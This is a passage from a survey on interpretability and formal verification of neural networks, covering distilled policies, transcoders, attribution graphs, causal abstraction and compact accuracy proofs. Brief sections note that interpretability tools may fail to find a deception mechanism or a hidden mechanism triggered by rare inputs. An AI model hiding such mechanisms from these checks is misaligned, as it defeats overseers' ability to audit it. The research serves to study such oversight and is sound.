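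| Task | Abstract states | Discounted failure probability in the model | Upper estimate of L | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of them constrains a probability. L would have to be about 0.001 to bring the error below 0.1. Setting γ to 0.5 would lower the bound for LunarLander to 0.13, but a crash ten steps away would then count only about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

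The true errors may be much smaller than these bounds suggest. The method estimates L from the probability that the model gave to the state that came next. If a fair coin decides the next state, even a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of ½, so the estimate is 0.5 although the true loss is zero. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the expected discounted reward in the model with the average measured in the real environment. The two differed by 0.04 for LunarLander and by 2.2 to 4.3 for the other tasks, where the theory's scaling of rewards allows values between −50 and 50. This is encouraging but, like the drone simulation, it is not a proof.

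The guarantee compares the distilled policy's behaviour in the real environment with its behaviour in the model, and does not cover the original network. In the experiments, the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the networks, but two policies can earn the same reward and fail in different situations. An engineer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the distilled policy. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) describes a procedure that trains the abstract model and its policy together from the start, so there is no separate network to imitate.

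### Deploying the tree itself

If the tree controls the system, its disagreements with the network no longer affect the proof. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general argument for using the simple model itself in high-stakes decisions. She argued that a perfect imitation makes the complicated model unnecessary, while an imperfect one misrepresents it on some inputs, so people can't be sure when to trust the imitation. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than, say, raw pixels.

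VIPER's results mostly fit this view. Its trees matched the networks' perfect scores on both versions of Pong and on the pole-balancing task. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, a tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%. That tree has 9,757 nodes, so a person could hardly read it.

Distillation reduced performance more in other attempts. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, report that two earlier methods of distilling networks into trees lost significant performance. For the drones, the calculated rate of full capture is 43.8% with the trees, against 48.2% in simulation with the networks. The 43.8% figure includes the random actions and approximate neighbours in the PRISM model, so the trees might achieve a different rate in flight. The trees imitate only the choice of movement, so the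 drones would presumably still need a network to compose their messages.

The network can be useful for training a tree even if it never controls anything. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree for the pole-balancing task without a finished network to imitate. After 200,000 runs it scored 104 out of 200, while VIPER's tree reached 200. They cite earlier work suggesting that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent a good solution. Small trees are also easier to repair, as the extra test in the toy Pong tree shows.

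Mern and colleagues combine the two models. From the current state, they simulate many possible futures under the network's policy and group them into a small tree of planned actions. The network stays in control, but at each step it can choose only among the actions that the tree allows. When it reaches the end of a branch, the program builds a new tree. A human operator can therefore see in advance every sequence of actions that the system might take before the next tree is built, but the tree does not prove that those actions are safe.

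Any errors in the model of the environment also remain when the tree is deployed. The proof for toy Pong assumes a ball that bounces without friction, and the proof for the balancing pole assumes simplified physics. Delgrange and colleagues have the advantage of measuring this kind of error instead of assuming it is zero, although their bounds are still too loose to use.

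## Do interpretable replacements for language models compute what the model computes?

People who study language models often want to know how a model arrives at an answer. One method is to build a *replacement model*, a copy of the language model in which some parts are swapped for more readable parts trained to imitate them. Researchers trace the steps through the copy and then attribute those steps to the original. For this to be valid, the copy must reach the same outputs as the original in the same way. Policy distillation requires less, because the engineer wants only a simpler model that makes the same decisions.

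### Transcoders

Researchers usually replace the MLPs, the feedforward networks inside each block of a transformer. An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A *transcoder* is a much wider MLP with one hidden layer, trained to give the same output as the original MLP while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it for an input x as

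z = ReLU(Ex + b), TC(x) = Dz + c.

The encoder weights E determine how strongly each hidden unit responds, and the decoder weights D determine what it adds to the output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the values in z).

The first term measures how badly the transcoder imitates the MLP. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A transcoder imitates the step from an MLP's input to its output, so researchers can follow a calculation through it. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes the model's values at one point by reconstructing them. The transcoder's hidden units are called *features*. One feature in GPT-2 responded most strongly to word endings such as "owski" and "chenko", so it seems to detect Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a transcoder for a larger model and found an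 interpretable pattern in 41.

A feature contributes directly to a later feature at the same token by an amount equal to its activation times a number computed from the two features' weights, which is the same for every text. If the activation is 2 and the number is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1 to the later feature's input.

### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed Anthropic's version of the method. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitated output at layer 3, for example, is

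ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁ holds the activations of the features in layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the weights with which they write to layer 3. All the layers train together, again with a penalty on activity. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 and 235 of them were active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter explanations. Several consecutive layers often seem to strengthen the same concept, and ordinary per-layer transcoders show each step separately. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves the model to supply Copenhagen's country, the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

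### The full replacement and the local one

In the *full* replacement model, the cross-layer transcoder supplies every MLP output, while attention works as usual. Errors in one layer feed into the next. For the 18-layer model, the best full replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

That was too far from the original for Ameisen and colleagues' purposes, so they drew their explanations from a *local* replacement model, built anew for each prompt:

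1. Run the original on the prompt. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the numbers by which it rescales, or normalises, its vectors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, but freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, add an *error term* equal to the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's.

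The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions. Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph* that leads from the prompt to the next token. Because the graphs can have millions of connections, the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

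### Why an exact match is not evidence

The local replacement model is built for a single prompt, and on that prompt it gives exactly the same output as the original model, however bad the transcoder is.

Suppose an MLP computes 3x, and x is 2 on a given prompt, so the MLP outputs 6. A poor transcoder computes x and outputs 2. An error term of 4 makes up the difference, so the total is still 6. A transcoder that always outputs zero would also match, with an error term of 6. These replacements differ from the MLP only when x changes. If we raise x to 3 but keep the error term at 4, the MLP outputs 9 and the first replacement outputs 7.

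Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanisms. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge further away. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how similarly the two models respond to the same internal change. One layer after such a change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

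The error terms also leave gaps in the explanation, because they have no incoming connections in the graph and nobody can trace where they come from. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with per-layer ones. The rest came from error terms. In another example, a user asked for a program that searches for passwords, and disguised the request with scrambled capitals and letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the disguised text was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. An auditor might particularly want to understand unusual prompts like this one.

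Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model looked back at that word. (Whether simplified attention still works on new inputs is a further question.)

Meaningful-looking features are also not strong evidence that a replacement computes what the model computes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The survey also points out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

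### Three fidelity figures that can't be compared

Other replacement models agree with their originals far more than 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) reports that the top token differs in 9.2% to 13.6% of cases. However, the three groups replaced different things and tested the replacements on different text.

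| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18-layer test model | Qwen-3 0.6B | A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model |
| What the new parts imitate | Every MLP | Every MLP | Only the change that fine-tuning made to each MLP |
| Test positions | Tokens that the original predicts correctly, with less than 80% confidence | One position in each of 150 prompts built from templates | Every position in 5 million tokens written by the original |
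| Same top token | 50% | 98.7% | 86.4% to 90.8% |

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately excluded tokens that are easy to predict, though including them would have raised their score. Almost any language model will correctly predict the token after "New York Ci", so a replacement matching the original model there is little evidence that the two compute the same thing.

Mao and colleagues tested prompts that an AI agent uses to manage its memory. A third of these prompts end where the model has to choose one of four commands (add, update, delete or none), so two models can easily agree on them. The 98.7% figure corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts. Agreement would also be easier if the replacement kept the original's attention patterns, but Mao and colleagues don't say whether it did in this test.

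Hu and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted to know what changed when developers turned an ordinary mathematics model into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought. Their *transcoder adapter* runs alongside the old MLP and adds an approximation of the change:

old MLP(x) + adapter(x) ≈ new MLP(x).

The old MLP stays in place and remains unexplained. Even without adapters, a hybrid of the old MLPs and the new model's other parts chose a different top token only 28.5% of the time. The adapters therefore removed between half and two thirds of the remaining disagreement. Retraining the MLPs without requiring them to be readable still left an error of 8.5%, so the readability requirement seems to account for little of the 9.2%.

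Small error rates also add up over a long text. At 9.2%, the two models would predict different tokens at nearly 370 positions in a 4,000-token response. Many of these differences must be harmless, because the models with adapters wrote coherent answers and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

### The same answer by a shorter route

All three figures compare outputs, and two networks can produce equal outputs by different steps. To see whether a cross-layer transcoder would recover steps that were already known, researchers set the weights of a small network by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer computes

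e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The same goes for g and h, so the sum reaches 2, and i becomes 1, only when the two values in each pair differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but when the penalty on activity was strong enough, it used no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote the results for both layers.

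One such feature could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Adding four of these features, each with signs that match a different input, gives i in a single step. A graph of this version has arrows from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and separate arrows from the inputs to i. It has no arrow from e to i, although i depends only on e, f, g and h in the original.

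We can tell the two apart by changing an intermediate value. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1. If we set e to 0 in the original, i falls from 1 to 0, but according to the one-step graph, i should stay at 1.

The training penalty favours this shortcut because, on that input, the true calculation involves three active units (e, g and i), while the shortcut needs only one. Writing to an extra layer also adds less to the penalty than a separate feature would, because the penalty on a cross-layer feature depends on the combined length of all its output weights. Roughly, one feature that writes to two layers with strength 1 has a penalty of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features would have a total penalty of 2. A per-layer transcoder can't use the shortcut because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

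There are signs of the same effect in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true steps in GPT-2. Some shortening is also intended, as with the Copenhagen chain. But in that example, Ameisen and colleagues noticed that Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph leaves out this interaction, so its explanation is unfaithful if the original model works that way too.

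Even when its outputs are right, the shortcut is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model worked through an intermediate step or looked up a memorised answer, or what will happen if they edit that step. It does no harm if the goal is only to predict the answers to those 16 inputs.

### Failing to find a mechanism

The problem is most serious when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) calls it the *proxy fidelity problem*. Suppose researchers search a replacement model for circuits that produce deception and find none. They can't conclude that the original model has none, because it may compute the same outputs differently. They can conclude only, in the survey's words, that "we did not find the deception mechanism in the proxy model".

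Mao and colleagues' work contains a harmless example of this inference. They looked for the features that let a model extract facts from a conversation and later use them to answer questions. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, removing the ten features that seemed most important had no detectable effect on either task, although the model still answered 34% of questions correctly. They argue that the 98.7% agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason.

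Agreement on the next token makes a poor transcoder less likely, but it does not show that the transcoder captured the steps that produced the token. The calculation might also be spread over too many features for a test of ten to reveal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing 100 features instead of ten raised the measured effect on fact extraction from 0.224 to 0.358. Mao and colleagues define their negative result narrowly, as the absence of a detectable contribution through the MLPs with attention held fixed. Under that definition the result is sound, but it is weaker evidence of what the small model can't do internally.

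### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much agreement on outputs reveals about agreement on other levels. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to test whether an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can stand in for a different model that users can reach only through a company's servers. None of the surrogates was trained to imitate another model.

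One test used yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. For each question, the researchers computed the log-odds, ln P(yes) − ln P(no), which measure how strongly the model favours "yes". They then distinguished three kinds of fidelity:

- *Prediction fidelity* is agreement on the log-odds.
- *Attribution fidelity* is agreement on how much the log-odds change when a piece of the prompt is removed.
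- *Mechanistic fidelity* is agreement on what happens inside the models. It covers their attention patterns, how far the final internal vector moves when a piece is removed, and how closely that movement points towards "yes" or "no".

The table gives the median r² for pairs of models. An r² of 1 means that a straight-line formula can predict one model's values perfectly from the other's, and 0 means that such a formula doesn't help predict them. The last three rows cover only open models.

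| Agreement on | Removing sentences | Removing single words |
|---|---|---|
| The answer (prediction) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The effect of each piece on the answer (attribution) | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each piece | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| How far the internal vector moves | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Whether it moves towards "yes" or "no" | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The effect of a piece of text on the answer depends on both the distance and the direction of the movement. When a sentence was removed, the distance was largely similar across models, but the direction was not. Attention patterns were the most similar across models, but they were almost useless for predicting sentence effects. One model's average attention explained about 0.2% of the variation in another's sentence effects. Two models can therefore have similar internals by one measure while relying on different parts of the text.

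Part of the gap between prediction and attribution arises because two competent models will both favour "yes" when the right answer is yes, which alone raises their agreement on the log-odds. Among questions whose right answer was yes, median fidelity was 0.50 for prediction and 0.43 for attribution. Among those whose right answer was no, it was 0.41 for prediction and 0.43 for attribution. When both models answered correctly, fidelity was higher for attribution than for prediction. So models don't always agree more on answers than on reasons, and high overall agreement on answers can be misleading.

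A surrogate can still be useful for some prompts. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen was 82% accurate at identifying the sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple comparison of words. On the remaining two thirds of prompts, Qwen's accuracy was only 47%.

A replacement model trained on the original's internal values may well be more faithful than an unrelated model. But the results support choosing a fidelity test that fits the claim being made, and agreement on answers is the wrong test for a claim about which features cause an answer.

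### Testing the explanation on the original

Researchers mainly address the proxy fidelity problem by treating the graph as a hypothesis and testing it on the original model. They pick a feature in the graph, run the original model, and change its MLP outputs as if that feature had been stronger, weaker or reversed. If the graph is right, the original model's later values and answer should change as predicted.

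*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a well-known case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answers "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate "Texas" feature. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been false, the predicted effect probably would not have appeared.

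The results often fit the predictions less closely. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. When they reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the feature for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

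Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. This is good evidence that the graphs reflect something about the original model, though the tests of individual explanations are coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once, held the attention patterns fixed, and tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

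Hu and colleagues also checked one of their findings on the original reasoning model. They traced the model's use of words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the adapter's features. Removing these features from the adapter cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy.

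Šekrst and Geld conclude that such interventions reduce the problem without removing it, because the features they change still come from the transcoder. The interventions can support or refute the claim that a particular feature matters, but they can't show that a mechanism is absent, because researchers can only suppress features they have found.

### Causal abstraction

Barez and colleagues suggest a more systematic test based on *causal abstraction*, in which a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers check this with *interchange interventions*, which copy an intermediate value from one run into another.

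For example, suppose the proposed algorithm for the small network with the hand-set weights first computes P (whether a and b differ) and Q (whether c and d differ), then answers yes if both are true.

1. Decide which part of the network corresponds to each step. Here P matches the pair (e, f), and Q matches (g, h).
2. Choose a base input and a source input. For the base (1, 1, 1, −1), P is false and Q is true, so the answer is no. For the source (1, −1, 1, 1), P is true.
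3. Run the algorithm on the base, but use the source's value of P. Now P and Q are both true, so the answer is yes.
4. Run the network on the source and record (e, f), which is (1, 0). Then run it on the base and overwrite (e, f) with those values. Since g is 1 and h is 0, the output is i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, which also means yes.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for each step of the algorithm. Count how often the two answers agree.

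The original network passes for every pair. The one-step version fails at step 4, because overwriting e and f has no effect on i, which stays at 0. So the test can distinguish two networks that produce the same output for all 16 inputs.

Barez and colleagues propose applying this to a replacement model by treating its features as the steps of the algorithm and running the interchanges on the original model. Researchers could also train the replacement to pass the test, instead of only rewarding it for similar values. The survey also suggests looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two models' internal computations can differ, given how well the replacement reconstructs the original, which would bring this work closer to proofs about circuits.

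### When the translation does the work

Step 1 was easy because each variable had its own pair of neurons. In a trained network, a concept may be spread over thousands of numbers, so researchers use an *alignment map* to translate the network's internal vector into the algorithm's variables and back. They normally use only linear maps, which compute weighted sums, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

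*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some such restriction, the test cannot rule out any algorithm. Under reasonable assumptions, there is an alignment map that matches any given neural network to any given algorithm.

The one-step network shows how this can happen. We translate the vector (a, b, c, d), taken just before the network's only step, into (P, b, Q, d). This loses no information, because we can recover a from P and b, and c from Q and d. We then repeat the earlier interchange. P is false for the base (1, 1, 1, −1), and we replace it with true. Since a must now differ from b, translating back gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). The one-step network then outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts.

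The same works for every pair of inputs, so the one-step network now passes perfectly, although it has no separate step that compares a with b. The map makes that comparison, but the test attributes it to the network. A linear map couldn't do this, because no weighted sum of a and b indicates whether they differ.

Requiring linear maps therefore makes the test somewhat informative again, but it assumes that the network stores its information linearly. If that is wrong, the test may reject a correct explanation. Allowing more complicated maps produces better matches, but those matches are weaker evidence for the explanation, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the right balance. A high score on an interchange test is hard to interpret without knowing which maps the researchers allowed.

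### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers could avoid many of these difficulties if they could interpret the original model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on their measures of interpretability and fidelity, even after the team filtered out the neurons' weaker activations. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits through the neurons themselves.

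If this finding holds up more widely, researchers will have less need for transcoders. Neurons are part of the original model, so a graph built from them needs no error terms for badly imitated MLPs, and an intervention changes something the model itself computes. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method also works with neurons in place of transcoder features, but its other steps stay the same, so the attention patterns are still frozen. People can also misread neurons, as they can features. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from examples of text, they mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 being added for one that detects any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because addition is simple enough to check every case.

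## Can an explanation of a network's internals support a proof about it?

The interventions described in the last section test an explanation on particular prompts, so they don't show how the model behaves on others. Some researchers have instead used explanations to prove facts about a model's behaviour on every input in a stated set. Knowing how a network works helps them shorten the proof, and they design the proof so that a mistaken explanation can't lead to a false conclusion.

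### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower limits on a network's accuracy, meaning the share of inputs that it answers correctly. Their proofs have two parts:

- a program that reads the network's weights and computes a number
- a mathematical argument that, for any weights whatsoever, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy.

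The researchers write the argument once and can then run the program on any network of the same design. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. This count excludes the time people spend studying the network beforehand.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, give the program a written explanation as a second input. They require the result to be a valid lower limit whatever the explanation contains. Otherwise, someone could supply an explanation that simply asserts a high accuracy. Their program works as follows:

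1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. For each input, find a lower limit on the idealised network's lead, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

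This applies the margin rule to one input at a time. A poor explanation makes the possible loss larger, so the program counts fewer inputs. The guaranteed accuracy is lower, but the guarantee still holds.

Proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy is easy if the bound can be loose or the proof can use unlimited computation. Every network is at least 0% accurate, and running a network on all its inputs gives the exact figure. Running it on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50% if all those answers are right. An explanation is useful if it leads to a better bound than running the network on inputs does, for the same amount of computation.

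### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a task they call Max-of-K, in which a transformer reads K numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiment, it read four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformer had one layer, a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

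There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so running a model on all of them takes about a minute. But each extra number multiplies the count by 64, so lists of 20 numbers would give about 10³⁶ possible inputs.

To solve the task, each model's head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to into the output. The hardest inputs have several numbers just below the largest. With one 50 and three 49s, for instance, the 50 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

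The first shortcut, called the cubic proof, uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. To show that the model is right on (31, 50, 12, 7), it is enough to check simpler sequences such as (31, 50, 31, 7) and (12, 50, 12, 7). So the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

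The sub-cubic proofs go further and consider only two of these three numbers at a time, assuming the worst about the third. This can lose a lot of precision. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y:

| | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |

The sum is never below 9, but minimising each part separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because the two minimums come from different values of y. Gross and colleagues avoid this with the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average of the second part, 0 or 10, into the first part. The first part is then 10 in both rows and the second is always between −1 and 1, so the separate minimums add up to 9. The trick works because the second part depends mostly on y, which they knew from studying the model.

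| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

They tried 102 proof strategies in all, 100 of them sub-cubic, and checked the approach on another 604 models with other values of K. The cubic proof is the most impressive result, since it needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower.

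The guarantee also depended partly on how well the explanation fit the model. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being read. Models closer to this pattern tended to have better guarantees, but even in the clearest case, closeness to the pattern explained only about 41% of the variation in guarantees between models.

### What the guarantee rules out

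A compact proof partly avoids the proxy fidelity problem described in the last section, because it doesn't assume the unexplained parts are harmless. Gross and colleagues describe their method as a *pessimal ablation*. An ordinary ablation replaces the parts an explanation leaves out with zeros or average values, but a pessimal one gives them the values that would do the most damage. The guarantee therefore holds even if those parts contain an undiscovered mechanism.

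But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs. It would hold even if the network had a hidden mechanism that responds to one rare sequence. In Filan's podcast interview *40* (2025), Gross says that the same kind of proof can give extra weight to particular inputs, or try to show that no input fails, but that the resulting guarantees might be much worse.

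### Why small leftovers become a large problem

The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is *compounding structureless errors*. An explanation never describes the weights perfectly, and the small differences that remain often look like random noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all add up in the same harmful direction.

The gap between the typical and the worst case grows when errors pass through several steps. If two 100 × 100 matrices are filled with random +1s and −1s, each entry in their product is a sum of 100 terms, which is typically around 10 in size but could be as large as 100. In the product of four such matrices, a typical entry is around 1,000 in size and the largest possible is 1,000,000.

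Max-of-K has the same problem because its attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Each matrix has one main pattern and a small, noisy remainder. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst case for the remainders, the limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They could find the real error by multiplying the matrices out in full, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that work.

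In the interview, Gross suggests training a network a little further to suppress noise that does nothing. This would change the network, so the proof would apply only to the new version. Noise from parts that do useful work elsewhere is harder to deal with, because removing it would damage the network. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. This might scale better, but it would not rule out an unlucky or deliberately arranged combination of errors.

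### Permutations, clock arithmetic and short stories

Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and given any two, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as performing them in turn. Under their explanation, the idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs symmetrically, so checking one pair is enough to find the margin between the correct answer's score and the next highest for every pair.

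They trained 100 networks, all of which were fully accurate. The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks had a guarantee near 100% and most of the others had 0%. They inspected the networks and found that 45 did not work as the explanation described. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and this advantage should grow with the number of permutations.

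Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% every time. The explanation correctly described how individual neurons group the permutations, but not how the neurons work together. Its proponents had tested it with interventions, and the results had not contradicted it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true and got similar results. Trying to write a proof exposed a gap that the interventions had missed. But a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have turned it into a proof badly.

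Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP, which the Max-of-K models lack. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 positions. Previous researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, it is

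∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running over a full circle. The result is largest when c = a + b, which is the right answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas.

This explanation let them put an upper bound on the approximation error for all inputs by examining each neuron once, without running the network on every pair of numbers. In the main network, the proved bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. The proof assumes the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and largely ignores how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The proof also covers only this step, not the accuracy of the whole network.

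In all these cases, people had to work out a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a *crosscoder*, which uses a single set of features to describe the values in many layers. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer. As with Prabhakar's merged networks, each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds some of its own.

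The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. They obtained informative limits within single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the proof tracks only the strongest one. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but it also increased reconstruction error by 20%. The researchers have not yet worked out equivalent limits for attention. Even a complete proof of this kind would cover the model's performance only on a fixed dataset, not on every text it might receive.

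*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls compact proofs a gold standard for judging explanations, but describes scaling them to much larger models as an open problem. The crosscoder results suggest that this problem is still unsolved.

### Circuits that provably match the network

A *circuit* is a part of a network that is meant to account for some behaviour. To test one, researchers keep the circuit, replace the values of everything else, and compare the result with the full network. They usually do this on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to cover a continuous region instead. They define two guarantees, both with a tolerance δ:

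- *Input robustness*: the removed parts have fixed values, such as zero. For every input in the region, the circuit's output is within δ of the full network's.
- *Patching robustness*: the input to the circuit is one of a fixed set of examples. The removed parts can take any values that they would have for some input in the region, and the circuit's output must always stay within δ of the full network's output for that example.

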